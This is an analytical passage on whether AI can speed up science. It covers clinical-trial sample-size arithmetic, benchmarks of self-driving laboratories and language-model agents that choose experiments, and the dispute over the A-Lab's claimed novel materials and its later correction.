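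Amodei's argument, at least in the 2024 essay, rests on the size of a drug's benefit, so the osteoporosis example weakens it less than it first appears to. The example shows that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, because a drug can succeed reliably and still have an effect so small that only a huge trial can measure it.

### What a larger effect can shorten

Statisticians can work out how many patients a larger effect would save. For a trial that compares a drug with a placebo on a measurement such as lung capacity, the usual formula is:

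**patients per group ≈ 15.7 × (σ ÷ δ)²**

δ is the true average difference between drug and placebo, and σ, the standard deviation, measures how much individual patients' results vary. The 15.7 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. Because the ratio is squared, doubling δ cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter.

The confidence intervals in rentosertib's Phase IIa trial imply a σ of about 180 mL. The table uses this value for 12-week trials of four hypothetical drugs for the same disease, assuming that hospitals recruit as fast as they did for rentosertib, when all 71 patients joined within nine months.

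| Effect of the drug | Difference after 12 weeks | Patients per group | Months to recruit two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows decline as much as nintedanib | 22 mL | 1,050 | 266 |
| Stops decline completely | 50 mL | 200 | 51 |
| Raises lung capacity as much as rentosertib appeared to | 119 mL | 36 | 9 |
| Raises it twice as much | 238 mL | 9 | 2 |

A drug that restored lung capacity could need less than a year of recruitment, while one that only slowed the decline would need 22 years. This difference strongly supports part of Amodei's case. The rentosertib result was inconclusive because the trial's groups of 17 or 18 people were half the size needed to detect even the large effect it seemed to find.

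In practice, researchers would follow each patient for longer rather than spend 22 years recruiting for a 12-week trial. After a year, a drug like nintedanib would produce a difference of 94 mL, and 58 patients per group would be enough if σ stayed the same. Results vary more over a year, so the real number would be higher, but still far below 1,050. Long follow-up partly makes up for small effects, so a drug with a large, fast effect could be tested with less of it.

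But a drug that prevents deterioration can't do better than a placebo until the patients on placebo get worse. The drug in the second row of the table prevents it completely, and testing it still requires 400 patients or a longer trial. If a disease takes five years to cause harm, even perfect prevention takes years to demonstrate. Teslo's extreme case is ageing, where researchers would have to follow large groups for decades to show that a treatment extends life.

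Osteoporosis lies somewhere in between. When a trial counts events such as fractures, the number required depends on how much the drug reduces the risk. By the standard formula, it takes about 247 fractures to show a 30% reduction and about 65 to show a 50% reduction. The more effective drug would have a much shorter trial, but its developers would still have to wait for about 65 fractures to occur.

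Safety testing also limits how small a trial can be. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people, however well it works. If rentosertib's effect turned out twice as large as Insilico planned for, Phase III would need 80 patients instead of 320. Recruitment would take six or seven months instead of 26, and the whole trial would take about 20 months instead of 39. But if half of the 80 took the drug, the trial would probably miss any side effect that affected fewer than one patient in 60. Regulators might accept that for a fatal disease with poor treatments, but not for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

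Other ways of shortening trials depend less on the drug. Researchers can plan to check the results partway through and stop early if the benefit is overwhelming. They can also combine Phase II and Phase III, which avoids a long pause between them. Novara and colleagues describe a trial of another lung-fibrosis drug, sufenidone, that uses 26-week results to choose a dose and then continues with 52 weeks of treatment. Regulators can accept surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements, such as bone density, that predict a later benefit. AI could help find these, but Teslo reports that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, largely because companies held the data separately and had little reason to pay for work that would help everyone.

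Regulators could also stop asking for trials that add nothing. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* gives the example of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological drugs. Laboratory tests can often establish that a copy matches the original, so an efficacy trial may be unnecessary. A drug for an untested Alzheimer's target still needs one, because no laboratory result can establish that it helps patients. For early trials, Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and sponsors only have to notify the regulator. She says trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States, though her evidence is informal interviews with people in the industry.

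Amodei's one-year timeline therefore seems possible for drugs with large, quick effects on common diseases, especially if regulators let the trial phases overlap. A year is too short for most slowly progressing diseases without better surrogate endpoints. The longest treatment courses in rentosertib's successive trials add up to 15 months, so the series would take more than a year even with instant recruitment and approval. Teslo is right that factors other than weak drugs cause most of the delay, but she gives too little weight to how much faster recruitment could be if drugs worked much better.

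### More approvals from trials of the same length

A higher success rate could speed up medical progress even if every trial took as long as before. The table assumes that 100 drugs enter Phase I each year and that later success rates remain the same as in Paul and colleagues' model, at 70% for Phase III and 91% for approval.

| Scenario | Phase I pass rate | Phase II pass rate | Approvals per year | Years from Phase I to market |
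|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 54% | 34% | 12 | 8 |
| Phase I as in the IQVIA analysis | 75% | 34% | 16 | 8 |
| Both as in the 2024 count | 87.5% | 40% | 22 | 8 |
| Phase II pass rate doubled | 54% | 68% | 23 | 8 |

If the 2024 count reflects AI's real effect, approvals would nearly double, but no drug would reach patients sooner after its first trial. The BCG analysis also assumed ordinary success rates in Phase III and, according to ProMarket, described the overall benefit as positive but modest. More approvals could still mean that a disease gets its first good treatment sooner. With five independent drugs in trials for the same disease, the chance that at least one reaches the market would rise from 46% to 72%. The gain would be smaller if all five acted on the same target, because they would tend to fail together.

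Raising the Phase I success rate increases the number of Phase II trials. In the third scenario, 87 or 88 drugs a year enter Phase II instead of 54, and more than half of them fail there. The extra trials need hospitals and patients, so they could slow recruitment for everyone. Doubling the Phase II success rate instead produces slightly more approvals from the original 54 Phase II trials, although more drugs would then need large Phase III trials.

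Choosing patients more carefully may be one way to raise the Phase II rate. Singhera and colleagues report that between 2011 and 2020, 46% of cancer drugs passed Phase II when researchers selected patients by a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, compared with 28% when they didn't. Drugs with a known biomarker may have been better understood to begin with, so selection might not explain the whole difference, but it clearly makes an effect easier to detect. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, testing it on everyone cuts the average effect to a quarter, and the trial needs about 16 times as many people. A trial that enrols only patients who can benefit has to screen four people for each one it enrols, but that is still only about a quarter of the number needed to test the drug on everyone.

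## Benchmarks of self-driving laboratories

A drug trial has to wait for patients, but many laboratory experiments take only minutes or hours. Self-driving laboratories could save a large share of the time spent on these experiments by combining software that chooses them well with robots that work through the night. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the basic design of these laboratories to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early drug discovery. Researchers have since published dozens of measurements of how much such laboratories speed up a search. Most count the experiments saved, which can be very different from the time saved.

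### How the software chooses an experiment

A small system at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows the process in a simple form. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, describe a robot that mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target colour. The four liquids must add up to 250 microlitres, and the laboratory repeats five steps:

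1. Software fits a model to the results so far. For any mixture, the model predicts the colour and estimates how far off the prediction might be.
2. A rule uses these predictions to choose the next mixture.
3. The robot pipettes the liquids into a small well and mixes them.
4. An instrument measures how much light the mixture absorbs at three wavelengths.
5. The software adds the measurement to its data, and the cycle starts again.

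The robot completed 48 cycles in about four hours without human help, or one every five minutes.

The usual method for the first two steps is Bayesian optimisation. It begins with a few random experiments (12 at Livermore) and fits a model that assumes similar recipes give similar results. The model is therefore confident about recipes close to those already tested and unsure about the rest. A common rule then picks the recipe with the highest expected improvement:

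**expected improvement of recipe x = average of max(0, y(x) − best result so far)**

Here y(x) is the result of recipe x, and the average covers every possible result under the model, weighted by its probability. Suppose the best yield so far is 60%. The model predicts a near-certain yield of 62% for recipe A, so its expected improvement is 2 points. Recipe B is equally likely to yield 40% or 80%. The lower yield would add nothing and the higher one would add 20 points, so its expected improvement is 10 points, and the software chooses B. The rule favours uncertain recipes when they might turn out very well, and small refinements when nothing else looks promising.

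### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define two ways to compare such a method with a reference method, such as choosing recipes at random:

**acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a goal ÷ experiments the tested method needs**

**enhancement factor = best result of the tested method after n experiments ÷ best result of the reference method after n experiments**

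Suppose a chemist wants a yield of 80%. Random choice reaches it on the 60th experiment and Bayesian optimisation on the 10th, so the acceleration factor is 60 ÷ 10, or 6. If the best yield from random choice is 64% after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80 ÷ 64, or 1.25.

The acceleration factor depends heavily on how ambitious the goal is. If 5% of all recipes are good enough, random choice has an even chance of finding one within 14 experiments. If only 1% are good enough, it takes 69 experiments, and if 0.1% are, it takes 693. A laboratory that always succeeded in 14 experiments would have an acceleration factor of about 1, 5 or 50 depending on the goal, even though its software worked equally well in each case.

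### What the published benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving laboratories, but only about 40% included an attempt to measure performance. Their review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The highest comes from a simulation based on real data about metal films, in which the software needed 100 steps to match 10,000 random samples.

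The review summarises the median as reaching top results six times faster than random sampling, but the figure means a sixth as many experiments, and the comparison isn't always with random sampling. Of the 33 acceleration factors it lists, 25 compare the software with random or evenly spread experiments, six compare it with another algorithm, and one compares a person with random choice. Only one compares optimisation software with human experts, on a simulated problem with one variable, the temperature of a synthesis. The software needed 10 trials and the experts needed 13 or 14, a factor of 1.3.

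Only seven of the 33 come from laboratories that physically ran both searches. The others replayed old data or used a computer model. The median of the seven is 18, which gives no sign that simulations exaggerate the benefit. But seven is a small sample, and researchers may be more eager to publish a large advantage than a small one.

Adesiji and colleagues also report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables. This makes sense, because with ten settings per variable, three variables allow a thousand recipes and six allow a million, and random choice soon becomes hopeless. Grouping the 33 values by number of variables gives weaker support for a steady rise:

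| Variables | Number of acceleration factors | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 to 10 | 6 | 9 |

Problems with three variables or fewer clearly benefit less. Above three variables, there is no obvious trend, perhaps because the studies differ in so many other ways.

Enhancement factors usually peak after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then decline as the reference method catches up. The peaks range from about 1.1 to 23. A study can have a large acceleration factor but a small enhancement factor. When Gongora and colleagues searched for a tougher structure, their software needed 18 times fewer experiments than a search that tested evenly spaced designs, but the enhancement factor was only 1.2. With a more demanding goal, the acceleration factor in the same study rises to 56.

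To explain the variation, Adesiji and colleagues simulated searches over two variables in which the results formed a single smooth hill. Making the hill taller raised the enhancement factor but hardly changed when the factor peaked. The factor can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median one, so if a typical recipe yields 40% and the best yields 80%, even perfect software can't average more than twice the result of random choice. Narrower hills took more experiments to find but gave the software a larger advantage. Measurement errors made narrow hills much harder to find. Results for a real material may have several peaks or change abruptly, so a single smooth hill is probably one of the easier cases.

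### Software compared with chemists

The review's best comparison of software with people comes from Shields and colleagues, who had 50 expert chemists and the software try to improve the yield of a reaction. Both chose from a large set of reactions whose results were already recorded. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the 15th the software was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did. Apparently the chemists started better because they knew chemistry, and the software overtook them because it made better use of the results as they came in.

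Language models might combine both strengths, but early tests were discouraging. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu had openly available models choose experiments in genetics and chemistry, then shuffled the results the models received. The models did just as well with shuffled results as with true ones, so they must have been relying on their training. Standard statistical methods consistently outperformed them.

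Newer models can learn from the data. Qin and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with an agent based on Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, on the same dye-mixing robot. They hid from the agent that the problem involved colours. The agent wrote its own code to analyse the measurements.

| Target colour | Experiments needed, Bayesian optimisation | Experiments needed, Claude agent | Acceleration factor |
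|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 | over 4 |

Part of the agent's advantage came from how each search began. The Bayesian method spent its first 12 experiments on random mixtures, and the agent had matched two of the three targets by then. The agent started with an equal mixture and the four pure liquids, as a sensible chemist might. Each method also had only one run per target. A fairer test would give the Bayesian method the same starting mixtures and repeat each search several times.

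Combining Bayesian optimisation with a language model may work better than using either alone. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that Bayesian optimisation improved when a language model supplied hypotheses, especially early in the search. This fits the test with 50 chemists, where prior knowledge helped most at the beginning.

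In the most direct contest so far, chemists slightly outperformed a language model. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues gave a language model and a team of chemists at the University of Liverpool the same robotic laboratory to search for a catalyst that uses light to produce hydrogen. Over 15 repeat tests each, the chemists' best recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen an hour, and the best recipes from two runs of the language model averaged 117 and 103. Chance could explain the gap between 126 and 117, but is unlikely to explain the gap between 126 and 103. The model also made a basic error at the outset. It treated the mass of a platinum compound as the mass of platinum alone, so it misjudged how much platinum its samples contained.

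*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chemists spent about 35 person-hours over 19 days thinking about 160 experiments. The language model needed about one hour, and the laboratory got through experiments twice as fast with it. If the robot would otherwise stand idle while people think, finding a slightly worse catalyst in half the time could be worthwhile, particularly if the team can use the saved time to search again.

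Möller and colleagues also tested their own system, in which a language model sets up and supervises Bayesian optimisation. It raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 58.8% in 23 experiments. People directing Bayesian optimisation on the same equipment had reached 63.9% when they had spent as much on materials as the agent, and 70.9% after 50 experiments. The agent's campaign cost 13% less in total and used less than half the starting material. But the agent never reached the 70.9% yield, so 50 divided by 23 is not a valid acceleration factor.

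### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The largest published experiment of this kind connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using it to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This technique makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria). GPT-5 designed plates with dozens of mixtures each, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months.

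The cheapest mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for a recipe that Olsen and colleagues published in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as Olsen and colleagues, but they took the older recipe's results from the 2025 paper instead of running it in Ginkgo's laboratory, so some of the difference could come from equipment or technique.

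Ginkgo's staff also made several changes after the third round. They switched to a different DNA design, improved the way they prepared the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Results improved sharply in the next round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. GPT-5 did have useful knowledge of its own, since it had proposed several of the cheap ingredients crucial to the older recipe before it received the paper.

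The published costs give a rough idea of where the savings came from. The older mixture cost $1,676 per litre and the new one about $1,280, a fall of 23%. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the older cost, so cheaper chemicals alone could have saved less than 10%. Most of the fall must have come from using less lysate and DNA. The standard procedure appears to have fixed the amounts of both in every reaction, so GPT-5 probably helped mainly by finding chemicals that produced more protein from those smaller amounts, with help from the better lysate.

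Nobody ran the same search with Bayesian optimisation or human designers, so this project has no acceleration factor. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that the model needed only three rounds and two months to set the record once it had the tools and papers. The paper also acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system. Smith and colleagues later tested one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made detectable amounts of nine.

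### Fewer experiments can take more days

A search with an acceleration factor of 6 can even take longer than random choice. Suppose each experiment takes a day and a laboratory can run 60 at once. Random choice doesn't depend on earlier results, so the laboratory can test 60 random recipes in one day. If Bayesian optimisation finds an equally good recipe in 10 experiments but runs them one after another, it takes 10 days, though it saves the materials for 50 experiments.

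Testing several recipes in each round saves time, but the software then has to choose them with less information. To measure this tradeoff, Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, had a robot at Argonne National Laboratory mix 128 colours in batches of 1 to 64. Smaller batches generally came closer to the target colour but took longer. With one colour at a time, the run lasted 8 hours and 12 minutes, and the laboratory spent 37% of that time moving samples between instruments.

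Several other projects have reported how long their experiments took. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent most of a day getting a magnetic resonance instrument to work properly. MIT's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information* describes a three-month search, guided by a language model and Bayesian optimisation, that found an eight-element fuel-cell catalyst.

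| Project | Experiments | Total time | Average time per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matching, Ginsburg and colleagues | 128 | 8.2 hours | 4 minutes |
| Colour matching, Qin and colleagues | 48 | 4 hours | 5 minutes |
| Protein synthesis, Smith and colleagues | 36,000 | 6 months | 7 minutes |
| Magnetic resonance, *Principles and Techniques* | 151 | 20.8 hours | 8 minutes |
| Fuel-cell catalyst, MIT | over 900 | 3 months | about 2.4 hours |
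| Chemical reaction, Möller and colleagues | 23 | 5.3 days | 5.6 hours |

These averages measure throughput, and a single test can take far longer from start to finish. Ginkgo's laboratory tested a mixture every seven minutes on average, but each reaction was supposed to run for 20 hours. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, but the project took six months. The rest of the time went on tasks such as designing and loading hundreds of plates, buying new ingredients and fixing problems with the process.

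Möller and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of a single campaign. The equipment was busy for 34 of the 128 hours and idle for the other 94, mostly overnight and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. The language model and its tools ran for a little over two hours. Eliminating that computing time would have shortened the campaign by less than 2%, while keeping the equipment constantly busy would have made it almost four times faster. Choosing experiments better could also save time by reducing the number needed, but the standard rule for expected improvement ignores how long each one takes. Möller and colleagues suggest that software should sometimes choose a short experiment over a much longer one that would be only slightly more informative. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule that subtracts an experiment's cost and risk from its expected value,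 and time could be included in the cost.

An acceleration factor also leaves out the work of building, programming and repairing the laboratory. Suppose a search takes 60 days by hand and 10 days with a robot that took 50 days to set up. The first search saves no time, and later ones save 50 days each only if they can use the same equipment. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), leaving out set-up and human labour, or running extra instruments in parallel, can raise the acceleration factor even while the number of confirmed findings per unit of resources falls. Shared facilities could spread the set-up work across more projects. Carnegie Mellon University has a 60,000-square-foot robotic laboratory with more than 80 major instruments (*The convergent laboratory*, 2026), but someone still has to adapt it to each new kind of experiment.

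In nearly all these benchmarks, people had already chosen the goal, the ingredients and the range of recipes to search, which may be the hardest part of the work. Möller and colleagues describe a search where those choices caused trouble. They asked their system for a mixture of alcohol and detergent that would make droplets sit on a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. The software tried a recipe with more alcohol than the robot could mix, and recorded the failure as 180 degrees, the worst possible result. Its next eight suggestions stayed below 20% alcohol. Later, a lamp moved slightly and spoiled two measurements, which the software also recorded as 180 degrees. After the agent noticed and corrected the mistake, the best result, 67.8 degrees, came from the highest alcohol level the robot could manage, about 50%. The agent concluded that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65 degrees.

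An angle, a colour or a quantity of hydrogen is easy to measure with a working instrument, but a laboratory that tries to make a new crystal also has to identify which compound it has made. The dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic powders, centred on this problem.

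## The A-Lab experiment and its correction

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders. On 29 November 2023, its builders and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon questioned whether any of them were new. More than two years later, *Nature* published a correction that dropped the claim of novelty but upheld most of the syntheses.

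### How the A-Lab chose and made its targets

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, chose their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, and used DeepMind's GNoME database as a second source of stability data. They looked for compounds that the Materials Project marked as theoretical, meaning they were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. Each target had to be stable according to the calculations, or less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom from being stable.

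The team left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. It also removed any composition that appeared in a reference handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were predicted to survive heating in air. The team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

For each target, software suggested up to five recipes based on 33,343 published ones. The first recipe used the most common ingredient for each element, and the others adapted recipes for similar compounds. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, for example, the software found a recipe for a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Another model estimated the temperature, 900 °C in this case.

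Robots then weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dried the mixture and put it in one of four furnaces, each holding up to eight samples. The furnaces stayed at their top temperature for four hours. After a sample cooled, a robot ground it and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. People still had to load ingredients, clean sample holders and fix occasional faults.

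A neural network compared each scan with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements, and listed the compounds most likely to be present. Another program checked the list by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern the proposed crystals would produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing between atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. It also estimates each compound's share of the powder. If the target made up more than half, the A-Lab moved on.

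When a recipe failed, a program called ARROWS3 revised it. The program assumes that solids usually react two at a time. It identifies which pair formed an unwanted compound and searches for ingredients that avoid that reaction. It also avoids intermediate compounds so stable that turning them into the target would release little energy.

Szymanski and colleagues describe how this worked for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they all formed the same two phosphates, which left only 8 meV per atom to drive the reaction to the target. ARROWS3 then proposed two new combinations of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, which left 77 meV per atom to drive the reaction, and at 1,000 °C the sample was 75% target.

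The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, and its team reported that it made 41 of the 58 targets, a 71% success rate. Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of the 41, and the other six depended on ARROWS3. Most of the 17 failures involved reactions too slow to finish in four hours of heating. The team later made two of the failed targets by hand, bringing the total to 43. It claimed a rate of more than two new materials a day and said that, to its knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets before. No human team attempted the same list, so the experiment can't provide a stage speedup or an acceleration factor.

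### Ordered predictions and disordered powders

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the paper in posts on X soon after it came out. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a fuller analysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024). The team examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new.

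Their most common objection concerned compositional disorder, in which elements share positions at random. Crystallographers can describe a shared position as, say, 70% sodium and 30% potassium, but the usual stability calculations require a whole atom in each position. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered crystals. If chemists know a compound only in its disordered form, an ordered version can look like a new material.

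Mg₃NiO₄, one of the 43 compounds, shows the problem. Chemists have long studied mixed crystals of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, in which the two metals share the same positions at random. The predicted Mg₃NiO₄ has almost the same structure, but each metal has its own positions, with nickel at the corners of each cube in the crystal and magnesium at the centre of each face.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish these two versions. A diffraction pattern has a peak at each angle where X-rays scattered from successive layers of atoms reinforce one another. In the ordered crystal, layers of pure magnesium alternate with layers that are half nickel, which should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees. In the disordered crystal, all these layers are the same on average, so the X-rays cancel out at that angle. The A-Lab's sample had no peak there, which matches the disordered crystal.

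The positions of the other peaks gave the size of the cubes, from which Leeman and colleagues could estimate the composition. By a rule of thumb called Vegard's law, the size changes in a straight line between the two pure oxides:

**cube size of the mixture = x × size for MgO + (1 − x) × size for NiO**

Here x is magnesium's share of the metal atoms. The cubes are 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. The sample's cubes were 4.203 wide, so x is about 0.74, close to the 0.75 in the recipe. The sample therefore had the right composition, but it was the disordered form that chemists already knew.

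The heat of the furnace helps to explain this result. Random mixing lowers a crystal's free energy, which determines the form it tends to take, by an amount that grows with temperature:

**free energy saved per metal atom = −kT × [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]**

In this formula k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. For Mg₃NiO₄ at 1,000 °C, random mixing lowers the free energy by 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom counting the oxygen. According to the A-Lab team's calculations, forming the ordered crystal from the two oxides would lower the energy by only 11 meV per atom. The disordered version should therefore be more stable unless putting the metals in random positions raises the energy a lot. The stability calculations are for absolute zero, where random mixing provides no such reduction in free energy.

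X-rays can't always distinguish ordered from disordered compounds so easily. Atoms scatter X-rays according to how many electrons they have, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51. The ordered and disordered versions of one claimed compound of lead, tin and antimony therefore have nearly identical patterns. Chemists reported the disordered version in the 1980s, and it is closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, order should add a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees and so couldn't have detected it.

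### Errors in reading the patterns

Of the 43 samples, 36 supposedly contained more than 50% of the target by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious problem with 35 of these:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted order, though a disordered version was known | 24 |
| Very poor match between the calculated and measured patterns | 18 |
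| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already known in the predicted form | 3 |

The 24 compounds in the first row are the two-thirds of claimed successes that Leeman and colleagues considered likely to be known disordered materials.

Some of the poor matches came from samples in which the reaction had not finished. The supposed Ba₂ZrSnO₆ produced several peaks that the A-Lab's analysis left unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances. By weight, 44% of their model was a barium tin oxide and 21% was a barium compound containing both tin and zirconium. The rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting ingredients.

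The refinement program's training may explain some of these mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on only eight diffraction patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The training rewarded reductions in a single number that measures the total mismatch between two patterns. But a small missing peak may rule out a structure while hardly changing that number, and slightly wrong peak shapes can change it a lot even though they matter very little. An expert would also check whether a mixture of known compounds explains the pattern just as well.

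The critique also had limits. Leeman and colleagues didn't have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs. They didn't refit every sample, and they warned that their own fits were not definitive. They often argued that if a known compound and a new one both fit the data, the known compound is the better explanation. That is a good reason to reject a claim of discovery, but it doesn't prove that the target was absent.

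They accepted that three compounds had probably formed as predicted, though other researchers had already reported all three by the time the paper came out. The most convincing was CaFe₂P₂O₉, whose synthesis ARROWS3 had improved. Its first known report, as a natural mineral, appeared after the A-Lab team submitted its paper in May 2023, so the A-Lab may have made this one compound before anyone else had described it.

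### Ceder's reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, responded on LinkedIn in December 2023. He wrote that his goal had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", and that he had "no doubt" a person could refine the patterns better, according to Chemistry World (2024). VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also provided new evidence that the compounds contained the right ingredients. This makes it less likely that the A-Lab produced something unrelated to its targets. But it can't show whether a crystal is ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

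*Nature* published the correction on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials". They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which wasn't new to the platform because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They reported that a manual re-analysis, reviewed by outside experts, confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

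Their explanation of "novel" is hard to reconcile with the original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). That version described the targets as new to the laboratory, but the same sentence also described 52 of the 58 as having no previous synthesis reports. The supplement to the corrected version lists earlier reports of the same or a related material for 44 of the 57 remaining targets.

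The list also suggests that the A-Lab did much better with familiar chemistry. If we include the two compounds finished by hand and the four inconclusive ones, the team made 38 of the 44 targets with earlier reports (86%) but only four of the 13 without (31%). This is partly because predicted materials, unlike those already made, may be impossible to make. The overall success rate is still a poor guide to how the A-Lab would do if all its targets were new.

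Removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ reduces the number of targets from 58 to 57, and the success rate depends on what counts as a success:

| What counts as a success | Compounds | Targets | Success rate | Compounds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 | 58 | 71% | 2.4 |
| Original paper, only samples that were more than half target | 34 | 58 | 59% | 2.0 |
| Corrected paper | 36 | 57 | 63% | 2.1 |
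| Leeman and colleagues, made as predicted | 3 | 58 | 5% | 0.2 |
| Leeman and colleagues, new to science | 0 | 58 | 0% | 0 |

The three compounds in the fourth row include one that the team finished by hand.

The gap between 63% and 5% comes mostly from different definitions of success. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered product as a success if it has the target's basic structure and overall composition. Leeman and colleagues don't, because order can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnet. Their standard makes more sense for claiming a discovery, since otherwise a laboratory could "discover" compounds that chemists have known for decades. The looser standard is reasonable for testing whether robots can make a powder of a given composition and structure. The A-Lab apparently passed that test for most of its targets, though many samples contained large amounts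 of other compounds.

The critics were therefore right about novelty and about the quality of the automated analysis, and Ceder largely conceded the second point within weeks. But the critics went too far when they wrote that the A-Lab paper did not prove that the materials could be made. In the later re-analysis, each of the 36 confirmed patterns could be explained only if the sample contained the target, whether ordered or disordered.

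### How long it took to find out what the A-Lab had made

The correction came 782 days after the original paper, 46 times as long as the experiment lasted. Analysing samples took up less than half of that time. Leeman and colleagues submitted their critique on 30 January 2024, nine weeks after the paper appeared, and *PRX Energy* published it that March. A laboratory with its own experts could presumably have checked the samples in weeks, before announcing any discoveries.

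Even a few weeks of expert checking would slow the A-Lab considerably. If one expert needed a day to check each of the 41 claimed successes, the A-Lab could confirm only one compound a day, however fast its robots worked. More experts would help, but Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. In that case, a faster furnace or a better recipe would only increase the number of samples waiting to be checked.

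Some better checks would have taken the A-Lab little extra time. The diffractometer scanned each sample for eight minutes, which added up to only about 47 of the 408 hours in the 17-day run. Scans several times longer would have made weak peaks easier to see, and starting them below 10 degrees would have covered the missing peak for MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄. Neither change would reliably distinguish tin from antimony. For such cases, chemists may need to use neutron diffraction, which doesn't depend on the number of electrons, or grow a single crystal large enough to study on its own.

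Better AI could probably have prevented many of the mistakes without any new measurements. Leeman and colleagues used the same refinement software as the A-Lab and had poorer data, but got more convincing results because they knew which existing compounds to test and which missing peaks mattered. Chemistry World quotes Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, as saying that a knowledgeable person would have to do this work until AI systems learned to handle elements that share positions. An AI that could do this work reliably would remove much of the delay.

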